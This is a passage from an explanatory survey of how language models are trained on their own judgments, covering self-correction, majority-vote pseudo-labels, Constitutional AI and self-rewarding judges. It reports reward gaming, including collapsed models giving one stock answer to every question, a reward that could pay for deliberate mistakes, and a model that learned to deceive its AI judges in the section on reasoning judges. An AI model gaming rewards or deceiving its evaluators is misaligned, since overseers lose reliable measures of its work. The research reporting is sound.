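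Those questions may need traces from a stronger model. After three rounds of this method, all three Qwen2.5 models did better on school maths than versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces for every question. On the medical questions, the largest model scored 68.7%, compared with 74.0% for the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Training on its own traces can improve a model's arithmetic, but it can't teach the model medical facts it doesn't know.

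### Revising without an answer key

So far the model has made separate attempts at each question. It could also learn from revisions of its own answers, but early models were bad at revising. When researchers asked them to review their reasoning and answer again, accuracy usually fell, as Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Reitich's GPT-4 example uses their results. Some of the others were:

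| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revising only wrong answers, using the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-3.5 did especially badly on questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options in these questions are often plausible, and a request to review the first answer may suggest that it was wrong. Other wordings of the request didn't raise accuracy above the first answer's either.

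The last column shows why earlier researchers had reported success. They had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which can raise accuracy even if the model cannot correct itself. After a wrong first answer to a five-option question, two different random guesses among the remaining four options will include the right one half the time. Guessing alone would therefore raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 achieved.

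Weak first instructions had also made revision look better than it was. On a writing task with set requirements, earlier researchers reported that revision raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first request, the score was 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

Revision can also fail on open-ended requests. In *Unlocking Recursive Thinking of LLMs*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refine its answers. An AI judge preferred the model's first answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 25.0% of the time, but its refined answers only 22.4% of the time. When a larger model did the refining, the figure rose to 33.3%.

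### Teaching a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used an answer key to teach a model to revise its answers. The key was available only during training, so afterwards the model had to decide by itself whether its first answer was wrong.

The researchers first tried training Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by imitation. The model attempted competition maths problems twice, and they trained it on the cases where a wrong answer became right. In another version, they paired wrong answers with right ones from separate attempts. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table compares these versions with SCoRe, the method they later developed. The last two columns convert the researchers' counts into repair and break rates.

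| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions and right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Artificial pairs and right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
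| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training only on successful revisions made the model change more right answers to wrong ones, because none of the examples showed it leaving a right answer alone. Adding examples in which both answers were right fixed this but also discouraged useful changes, and with the artificial pairs the model stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues also compared the wording of first and second attempts and found that the models trained by imitation often made no edits. A model can easily learn to repeat its first answer from examples in which both answers are right.

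Imitation also created a mismatch between training and use, because the examples contained the original model's mistakes and the trained model made different ones. As training on artificial pairs went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded correct second attempts, both attempts improved and the gap between them didn't grow. A model can earn that reward by revising well, or by getting the answer right first and repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the model learned to repeat its first answer.

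SCoRe makes repetition less attractive in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt and pays a penalty if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. It can therefore improve only by changing its answers. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

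where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a mistake earns 1 + α, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and breaking a right answer costs α.

If α is above 1, a model could earn more under this reward by making mistakes and then correcting them. The first attempt also earns r₁, so two right answers earn 2 in total, while a mistake followed by a correction earns 1 + α. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this in the maths experiment, where first attempts improved by 7.4 points.

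On its second attempts at the 500 test problems, the model trained with SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones. In one of the corrected problems, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers correctly to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and got the right answer of 3. On programming problems, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6% with SCoRe, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% for Gemini 1.0 Pro without that training.

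Both stages contributed to the gains from revision. Revision added 4.4 points on the maths problems with the full method, but only 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the first attempt, first-attempt accuracy reached 61.8%, slightly higher than SCoRe's 60.0%, but revision lowered it to 59.4%. A developer who only wants good first judgments may therefore gain nothing by teaching revision.

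If a model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as the model trained with SCoRe, revision would stop improving its accuracy once about 86% of its first answers were right. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so later rounds might work less well.

### Revision in reasoning models

Newer reasoning models usually revise within a single trace, and some do it well, as Qwen 3.8 Max did on picture puzzles. But developers often train these models by rewarding only the final answer, which does little to improve the reasoning on questions a model already gets right.

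The reason is clearest in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. It samples several attempts at a question and scores each one by

(R − average R) / standard deviation of R

where R is the attempt's reward. If every attempt is right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. The same is true if every attempt is wrong.

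In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, Yao, Huang and colleagues use the questions a model always gets right to improve how it reasons. The model rewrites its reasoning traces to make them more organised, coherent and accurate, then answers again from the rewritten versions. If all the new answers are right, only the rewritten traces earn a reward. On harder questions, training is unchanged.

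They tested this on Qwen3 models of three sizes. Traces became 35% to 46% shorter, although the instructions didn't mention length, and average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.6 points. Another AI model rated the reasoning 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, while ordinary GRPO changed the rating by at most 1.5 points. The rating model may simply give tidy writing higher scores, but the shorter traces save computation without much loss of accuracy. Here the later judgment is a better version of the reasoning, and the answer key is used only to check that rewriting hasn't made the answer wrong.

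### Code models that improve and then get worse

Developers can easily check programs by running them. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), Qwen2.5 models learned to program by reinforcement learning. They wrote 16 programs for each problem, and each program earned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

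The reward here measured real success, and it fell, unlike in failures where a model keeps earning high rewards while its real accuracy drops. Lin's explanation is that continued training narrowed the model's behaviour around a few patterns and overwrote its general knowledge of programming. This remains a hypothesis because the experiments didn't track the variety of the programs during training.

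The most common safeguard, a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, did not help. Over three consecutive training periods of 50 steps each, models with the penalty ended each period at 10% or below. The model without it ended at 6%, 75% and 22%.

Lin then tested other remedies on chains of ten 20-step periods. One was early stopping with rollback, in which each period starts from the best version in the previous one and ends about three steps after the point where that version appeared. Another was to replace the plain training rule with GRPO. The results for the larger model were:

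| Method | Runs | Average accuracy at the end | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 5 | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% |
| Early stopping with rollback | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |
| GRPO with early stopping and rollback | 3 | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% |

Both remedies probably helped, but neither prevented accuracy from falling. Within each period, accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 17.6 points under plain training and 16.5 under GRPO. When Lin combined the two remedies, one of the three runs was still at about 33% accuracy after nine periods but ended the tenth at zero.

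Choosing the peak after seeing the results exaggerates the average drop, as it does with long traces. That can't explain a fall from 81% to almost zero, though the curve comes from a single run. It is also unclear how much ability the models lost overall. Five periods of plain training lowered accuracy on one set of Python problems from 25.0% to 12.3%, but models trained in the same way scored 41.5% on another set, higher than an untrained model more than four times their size.

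### Checking the model as well as its answers

An answer key can guarantee that a model trains on correct answers, but not that the training improves the model. AlphaGo Zero used a separate 400-game test to check for improvement, and Lin's rollback rule similarly chooses a version by its measured accuracy.

The test also needs to include tasks other than the one used in training. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school maths with an earlier method that teaches a model to prefer its correct solutions to its wrong ones. Over three rounds, its maths score stayed between 91% and 92%, but its score on medical questions fell from 52.6% after the first round to 41.3% after the third. When Zhong and colleagues selected the training traces their own way, the medical score stayed at about 53.5%. Both versions learned only from checked answers, and the difference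 between them could not have been seen from the maths scores alone.

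## Training on the model's most common answer

When there is no answer key, developers can have the model answer each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. This answer is called a pseudo-label. In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. After each update, the new model produces the pseudo-labels for the next questions.

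The model's most common answer serves as the later judgment. Scattered mistakes rarely become the most common answer, but a shared error can, just as an error shared by a person's guesses remains when the guesses are averaged.

### Two questions with the same starting accuracy

Suppose a model answers an algebra question and a probability question, and gets each right 40% of the time. On the algebra question, its wrong answers are scattered, with none making up more than 5% of its attempts. In a vote over 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer gets about 3 at most. Training rewards the most common answer, which here is the right one, so accuracy climbs towards 100%.

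On the probability question, one tempting wrong answer makes up 45% of attempts, so it gets about 29 votes to the right answer's 26. The right answer will still get the most votes about a third of the time by luck. But the wrong answer wins more often, and each win makes it more common in the next round, so training will usually push accuracy towards 0%.

Training then raises average accuracy on the two questions from 40% to 50%, but the model now almost never produces the right answer to the probability question. Before training, five attempts at that question would include the right answer 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), and anyone able to check the attempts could have picked it out.

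*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Real training, however, uses many questions, and what a model learns from one can change its answers to the others.

### Early gains in mathematics

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied the method to the test questions themselves, without using the answers. They call this test-time reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers for the vote and then trained on 32 of them. The tests included the AMC, a maths competition that is easier than the AIME. Accuracy before and after training was:

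| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

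The gains in maths are large, and the models did more than learn to repeat their original votes. On the AMC, the smallest model's single answers after training were over 20 points more accurate than its votes before training.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, so it probably ran out of space on many of them. After training on those problems, it got 71.2% right and its answers averaged 624 tokens.

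Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) later reported similar evidence in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Majority-vote training on the 30 AIME problems alone raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy to 65.5%, about double its starting level. The model still failed most of the AIME problems, so it can't have learned much new mathematics from them.

Zuo and colleagues also asked why training works when the most common answer is often wrong. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME, the most common answer was initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. This can happen because a wrong answer correctly gets no reward unless it matches the most common answer. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and makes up 17% of attempts, while the right answer makes up 5%. The other 78% of attempts are also wrong, and they correctly get no reward.

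The 92% figure doesn't show that training makes correct answers more likely. In this example, 78% of the rewards are correct, but the only answer that training makes more likely is wrong.

### Collapse after the early gains

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for longer and on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, treating the most common of 32 answers as correct, and tested it on AIME and AMC problems that it hadn't trained on. For comparison, they trained another copy with the real answers.

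At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of the copy trained with real answers. The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy on this set rose just as fast at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the copy trained with real answers kept improving. The same decline appeared on one of the easier sets when the researchers trained on it for more than two passes.

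The training reward jumped as accuracy fell, a failure known as collapse. The collapsed model responded to every question with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. Because the rule rewards only agreement, a model that always gives one answer earns the maximum reward.

Training on a small test set didn't cause such a collapse. With only 30 AIME questions, the model soon settled on one answer for each question, so training had nothing left to reinforce. The researchers conjecture that a large set causes collapse because it keeps supplying new questions on which the model's attempts disagree, and a stock answer is an easy way to make them agree. This explanation fits what they saw.

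They tried three ways to prevent collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of questions with known answers. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point for the other tests too.
- They took all the votes from the original model and never updated them. Training was much steadier and reached a similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the third of the problems where the original model agreed with itself most. This kept accuracy rising through three passes over the data.

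Early stopping is the most direct remedy, but it brings back a small answer key.

### Other subjects, other models and rewards for certainty

Much of this success comes from Qwen models whose earlier training included a great deal of mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on several subjects, using 1,024 training questions. Majority-vote training produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths-specialised model, which improved on both maths and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

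By step 846, Qwen2.5-3B was answering 0 to unrelated questions. When one question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts at the question also ended in 0, so it earned the full reward.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, whereas Zuo and colleagues had raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 43.9% to 61.6%. The two teams used different training questions. Zuo and colleagues also tested the model on the same problems they trained it on, while Rahman and colleagues tested it on new ones.

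Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding self-certainty, which needs no vote. At each point in its answer, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer:

r = average of KL(U ‖ p)

where p stands for the model's probabilities, U for equal probabilities, and KL for a standard measure of the difference between them. With only two possible tokens, the reward would be 0 for a 50–50 split, 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1. Nothing in the formula depends on the answer being right, and a model can raise its reward simply by becoming surer of whatever it writes. In these experiments, training on self-certainty ended in collapse for every model and subject. Even the specialised Qwen model collapsed on mathematics after about 200 steps.

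Fine-tuning a model beforehand can make majority-vote training work. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Majority-vote training then substantially improved only the models trained on full traces. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Rahman and colleagues think the traces help by teaching the model to give answers that its reasoning supports. But the researchers kept only traces that ended in the right answer, so this method still uses an answer key before majority-vote training begins.

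### When wrong labels cancel out

The best evidence for majority-vote training comes from Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They argue that looking at one question at a time, as in the probability example, misses how training works. The training rule calculates a shift in the model's adjustable numbers for each question in a batch, then adds the shifts together and makes a single change. In their measurements, a question's own shift accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label on one question therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the model in the same direction.

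Each shift can be represented as an arrow. In a hypothetical batch of 256 questions, the correct labels would give each question an arrow of length 1. Most of each arrow is specific to its question, but each has a component of length 0.15 in a useful direction that all the questions share, perhaps towards more careful algebra. The shared components add up to 256 × 0.15, or about 38.

Suppose 100 of the labels are wrong, and each adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about √100, or 10. If they all point the same way, their sum has a length of 100, much larger than the useful signal of 38. Making the batch four times as large would quadruple the useful signal but only double the sum of unrelated errors. A larger batch doesn't help with a shared error, because that error grows as fast as the signal.

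Errors are likely to be unrelated when the model misreads one question and drops a minus sign in another, but they push the model in the same direction when one habit or misconception causes them all. A stock answer is an extreme case, since each question on which it is the most common answer makes the model more likely to give it on all questions. This may be why collapse is so sudden once it begins.

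Wilson, Huang and Huang tested the idea on five Qwen and Llama models by comparing the direction of change under different rewards with the direction under the real answers. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Majority voting scored between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.) The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

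| Source of the rewards | Rewards that were wrong | Agreement with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Real answers, with some rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Real answers, with rewards flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Real answers, with more rewards flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| The model's self-certainty | not applicable | 0.90 |

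Random and length-based flips made the same number of rewards wrong but had very different effects. The length-based flips denied rewards to the longest right answers and gave them to the shortest wrong ones, so every question pushed the model towards short answers.

Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance in full training runs when they replaced some of the real answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. Replacing up to 30% usually made little difference. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with 70% replaced, but Llama models got worse with 50% replaced.

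Cancellation can also correct the majority answer on questions where it starts out wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang gave Qwen3-4B majority-vote training and tested it on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. At the start, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, 13 of those (20%) had become right, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Of the majority answers that were right at the start, 4.4% had become wrong. The probability question in the earlier example might be corrected in the same way if the model trains on many different questions rather than repeatedly on that one.

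Training on real answers still produced a better model. On all 500 MATH-500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with real answers. The accuracy of single answers rose almost as much with majority-vote training (23.7 points) as with real answers (26.2). So majority-vote training improved votes much less than single answers. It mainly taught the model to give in one try the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting, which is what bootstrapping from later judgments is supposed to do.

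The run was also short, ending after 26 steps and about 6,700 questions. Accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, saw majority-vote training of the same Qwen3-4B model collapse after about 50 steps. The favourable result therefore comes from the period before collapse and doesn't show that the errors would keep cancelling in a longer run. Over the nine steps that Wilson, Huang and Huang examined most closely, the errors were already building up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

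The two teams also differ on whether to update the votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang found that votes from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but supplied only 63% of the useful change in a single step, compared with 98% for fresh votes. Shafayat and colleagues found that the original model's votes made long training safer. Both findings can be true, since fresh votes may supply more useful change at each step but also let the model drift towards answers that are easy to agree on.

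A developer without an answer key can't easily use this theory to decide whether training is safe, because measuring the errors' direction requires the correct answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published a month later, still describes it as an obstacle that there is no formal framework for telling when pseudo-labels are reliable.

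### Checking the votes with a program

One remedy is to give more votes to answers that pass an external check. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model turns each solution into a short computer program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets five votes instead of one.

The check is unreliable. It passed 59% of Llama-3.2-3B's correct solutions, but only 39% of the solutions it passed were correct, which implies that it also passed about 23% of the wrong ones. Even so, it could reverse the vote on the probability question. Of the 26 right answers, about 15 would pass, giving 15 × 5 + 11 = 86 votes. Of the 29 copies of the wrong answer, about 7 would pass, giving 7 × 5 + 22 = 57 votes.

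This assumes that the tempting wrong answer passes no more often than other wrong answers. It might pass more often, because the program follows the solution's own reasoning. Running the program can expose an arithmetic error, but if the solution sets up the problem wrongly, the program may contain the same mistake.

Voting with the check did better than plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and maths test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on the AIME, from 48.9% to 50.9% on the AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The AIME gain is only one or two problems out of 30. When the second model checked solutions without running any programs, the AIME score was 18.3%, so both parts of the check seem to have helped. Counting only the answers that passed was less reliable than giving them extra votes, as we would expect when the check is error-prone.

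The method made a much larger difference on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Before training, the model got 52.1% right. Plain majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6%, while training with checked votes raised it to 78.5%. A logic solver can test the statements in these puzzles directly, and the benefit of checking depends heavily on having a tool that can verify answers.

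### Penalising low agreement

RESTRAIN, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses no outside check and changes how training treats disagreement among the model's answers in three ways. Every answer the model gives can earn some credit, with more for the more common ones. If no answer gets at least 3 of 16 votes, the method treats them all as wrong and makes them all less likely. Questions on which the original model was inconsistent have less influence throughout training.

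Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 DAPO problems and tested it on four sets of maths questions and two of mostly science questions. The average accuracy was:

| Training | All six tests | The four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 34.3% |
| Majority vote | 42.2% | 40.0% |
| Majority vote, using the original model's votes | 43.1% | 40.7% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% | 46.1% |
| Real answers | 51.4% | 49.0% |

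Across all six tests, RESTRAIN nearly matched training with real answers, but this is partly because it did unusually well on science, which it hadn't trained on. On maths, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between majority voting and real answers. For a second model, OctoThinker-8B, the average over all six tests was 30.6% with majority voting, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with real answers.

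The first two parts of the method were essential. Without partial credit for less common answers, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model. Without the penalty for low agreement, the average was 42.1%, no better than majority voting. Raising the threshold from 3 votes to 5, or making the penalty too large, also reduced accuracy significantly. A developer would need some questions with known answers to find settings that work.

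RESTRAIN is better suited to scattered errors than to a popular wrong answer. On the probability question, the wrong answer would get about 7 of 16 votes, well above the threshold, so the penalty wouldn't apply. Partial credit would help the model keep giving the right answer for longer, but the wrong one would still get more credit. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a pseudo-label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise using the votes to rule out unlikely answers. That avoids learning from weak majorities, but it would still accept a mistake that the model makes almost every time.

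## Training on self-judgment where no answer key exists

Majority voting works only when a program can tell which of a model's answers are the same, which it can't do with 64 different essays or moral arguments. A considered judgment would be especially useful on questions that call for such answers, because people disagree about them and careful experts are expensive. Developers have therefore had models judge their own work. In a method from 2022, the model revises its answers to fit written principles. In another from 2024, it scores its answers and learns to prefer the ones it scored highest.

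### Revising against written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a model at the AI company Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without having people label answers as harmful. They began with a model that earlier training had made helpful but willing to assist with harmful requests. The first stage works like this:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi.
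2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer in light of it.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. In the wifi example, it now advises against hacking because this would invade the neighbour's privacy.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until there are four revisions.
5. The developers fine-tune another copy of the model, one without the helpfulness training, on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. It learns to give the revised kind of answer at once.

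Bai and colleagues used about 183,000 such prompts. To measure the effect of revision, they scored the answers with models trained on people's preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, but helpfulness scores fell. A score that combined the two also rose, so whether the later answer was better depended on the standard.

The criticisms seem to have mattered little. The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and its revisions were almost as harmless when it rewrote the answer without criticizing it first. The model could evidently make an answer less harmful without correctly identifying what was wrong with it.

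In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices train a scoring model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. People who talked to the finished models and compared their answers preferred the new model to one trained on human labels of harm.

Human ratings are better evidence than a model's judgment, but Bai and colleagues had changed the standard by telling raters to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. Earlier labels had tended to favour evasive answers, so the comparison favoured the new model. When trained for too long, the new model also began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

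Others have since used the method with mixed results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites work in which the method made the much smaller Llama 3-8B break down. The paper also reports that the developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, used a similar approach with principles based on Swiss constitutional values.

### Models that score their own answers

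In Constitutional AI, the scoring model stays fixed while the main model learns. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, wanted the judge to improve too, so they used one model for both jobs. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging, keeping only judgments that agreed with people's rankings. Each round then has three steps:

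1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5, with a short justification. It does this three times, and a program averages the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the winner and less likely to write answers like the loser.

The tuned model writes and scores the answers in the next round. To measure progress, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 chose the Llama model's answers 9.9% of the time before any self-scoring, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two.

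The answers also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and they too preferred the later versions. On tests with known answers, though, the model got slightly worse, falling from 57.5% to 53.1% on science questions and from 60.3% to 57.7% on school maths.

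The judge improved mainly because of the human rankings. Its agreement with people's preferences between two answers rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after it was trained on the judging examples, and then to 81.7% over the two rounds of self-scoring. About 14 of the 17 points came before the model was trained on its own scores.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method for longer with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and chose shorter answers when scores were close. It compared this with a version that also trained the judge. In that version, the model takes on a third role as meta-judge, comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer and choosing the more accurate one. Training then favours judgments like the winner. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after a correction for length:

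| Round | Self-rewarding | With the meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Ordinary self-rewarding had nearly levelled off by the fourth round. The meta-judge version kept improving by this measure, but its judgments became less discriminating. The meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time before its first round of training and 98% of the time afterwards, whatever the quality of the answer. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones.

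The judge's agreement with human rankings also improved at first, but this didn't last. The meta-judge had added a second layer of unchecked judgment on top of the first. The answers may still have improved, but GPT-4's preferences can't distinguish that from the model learning to match those preferences.

Later, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge each step of its own mathematical solution instead of the whole answer.

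### Giving the judge time to reason

If the judge limits progress, letting it reason before giving a verdict might help. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning made their larger models more accurate on 438 comparisons of answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It also made them overconfident. Once a model had written an argument for one answer, it usually gave that answer a probability close to 100%. A model trained on these probabilities gave more extreme responses. The best remedy was to limit every probability to between 40% and 60%, which kept the verdict but removed most of the confidence.

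Weaker judges may not benefit from reasoning. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Asking them to reason lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 68.8% to 58.8% and left Qwen2.5-7B's almost unchanged, at 77.5%.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models when their reasoning led to the verdict people had given. Both models reached 81% to 85%, depending on which set of human preferences they learned from. Some of this gain came from the human verdicts rather than the reasoning. When the researchers trained Llama on the same preferences to produce a score without reasoning, it reached 79.7% and 83.9%, compared with 81.1% and 84.1% with reasoning. Reasoning helped Qwen more, adding 3 points with one set of preferences and 8 with the other.

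A judge can also learn from its own reasoning if someone plants the errors it has to find. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model describe pictures and then rewrite some descriptions with false details, such as the wrong number of objects. The original should be better, so the researchers kept only the reasoning that chose it. For questions with short answers, they instead treated the model's most common answer as correct, though it can be wrong if the model often repeats the same mistake. Over four rounds, the judge's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on one test and from 49.9% to 53.9% on another, then levelled off.

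High agreement on a fixed test doesn't make a judge safe to train against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the large model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. Reasoning raised a smaller judge's agreement with it from 79.8% to 85.0%. The researchers also used small judges to train other models. Models trained with non-reasoning judges earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose as well, which looked like success.

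But the researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these models and found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what users asked. The model, a small Llama, also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in its training. On a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Two model judges can therefore share a weakness, so their agreement is not an external check. This makes GPT-4's preferences much weaker evidence that the self-rewarding models improved, though it doesn't prove that those models were deceiving GPT-4.

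### A judge of philosophical arguments

The hardest questions to check are those that people can settle only by argument, if at all, such as whether people have free will or which moral theory is best. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls these conceptual questions. It proposes rating the arguments instead of the conclusions, since people who disagree about free will can still agree that a particular argument fails.

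One example is an argument meant to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique at or near 0 out of 1, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the second premise assumes that her moral beliefs are true. The experts rated this one at or near 1. Claude Opus 4 analysed the first critique point by point and gave it 0.9.

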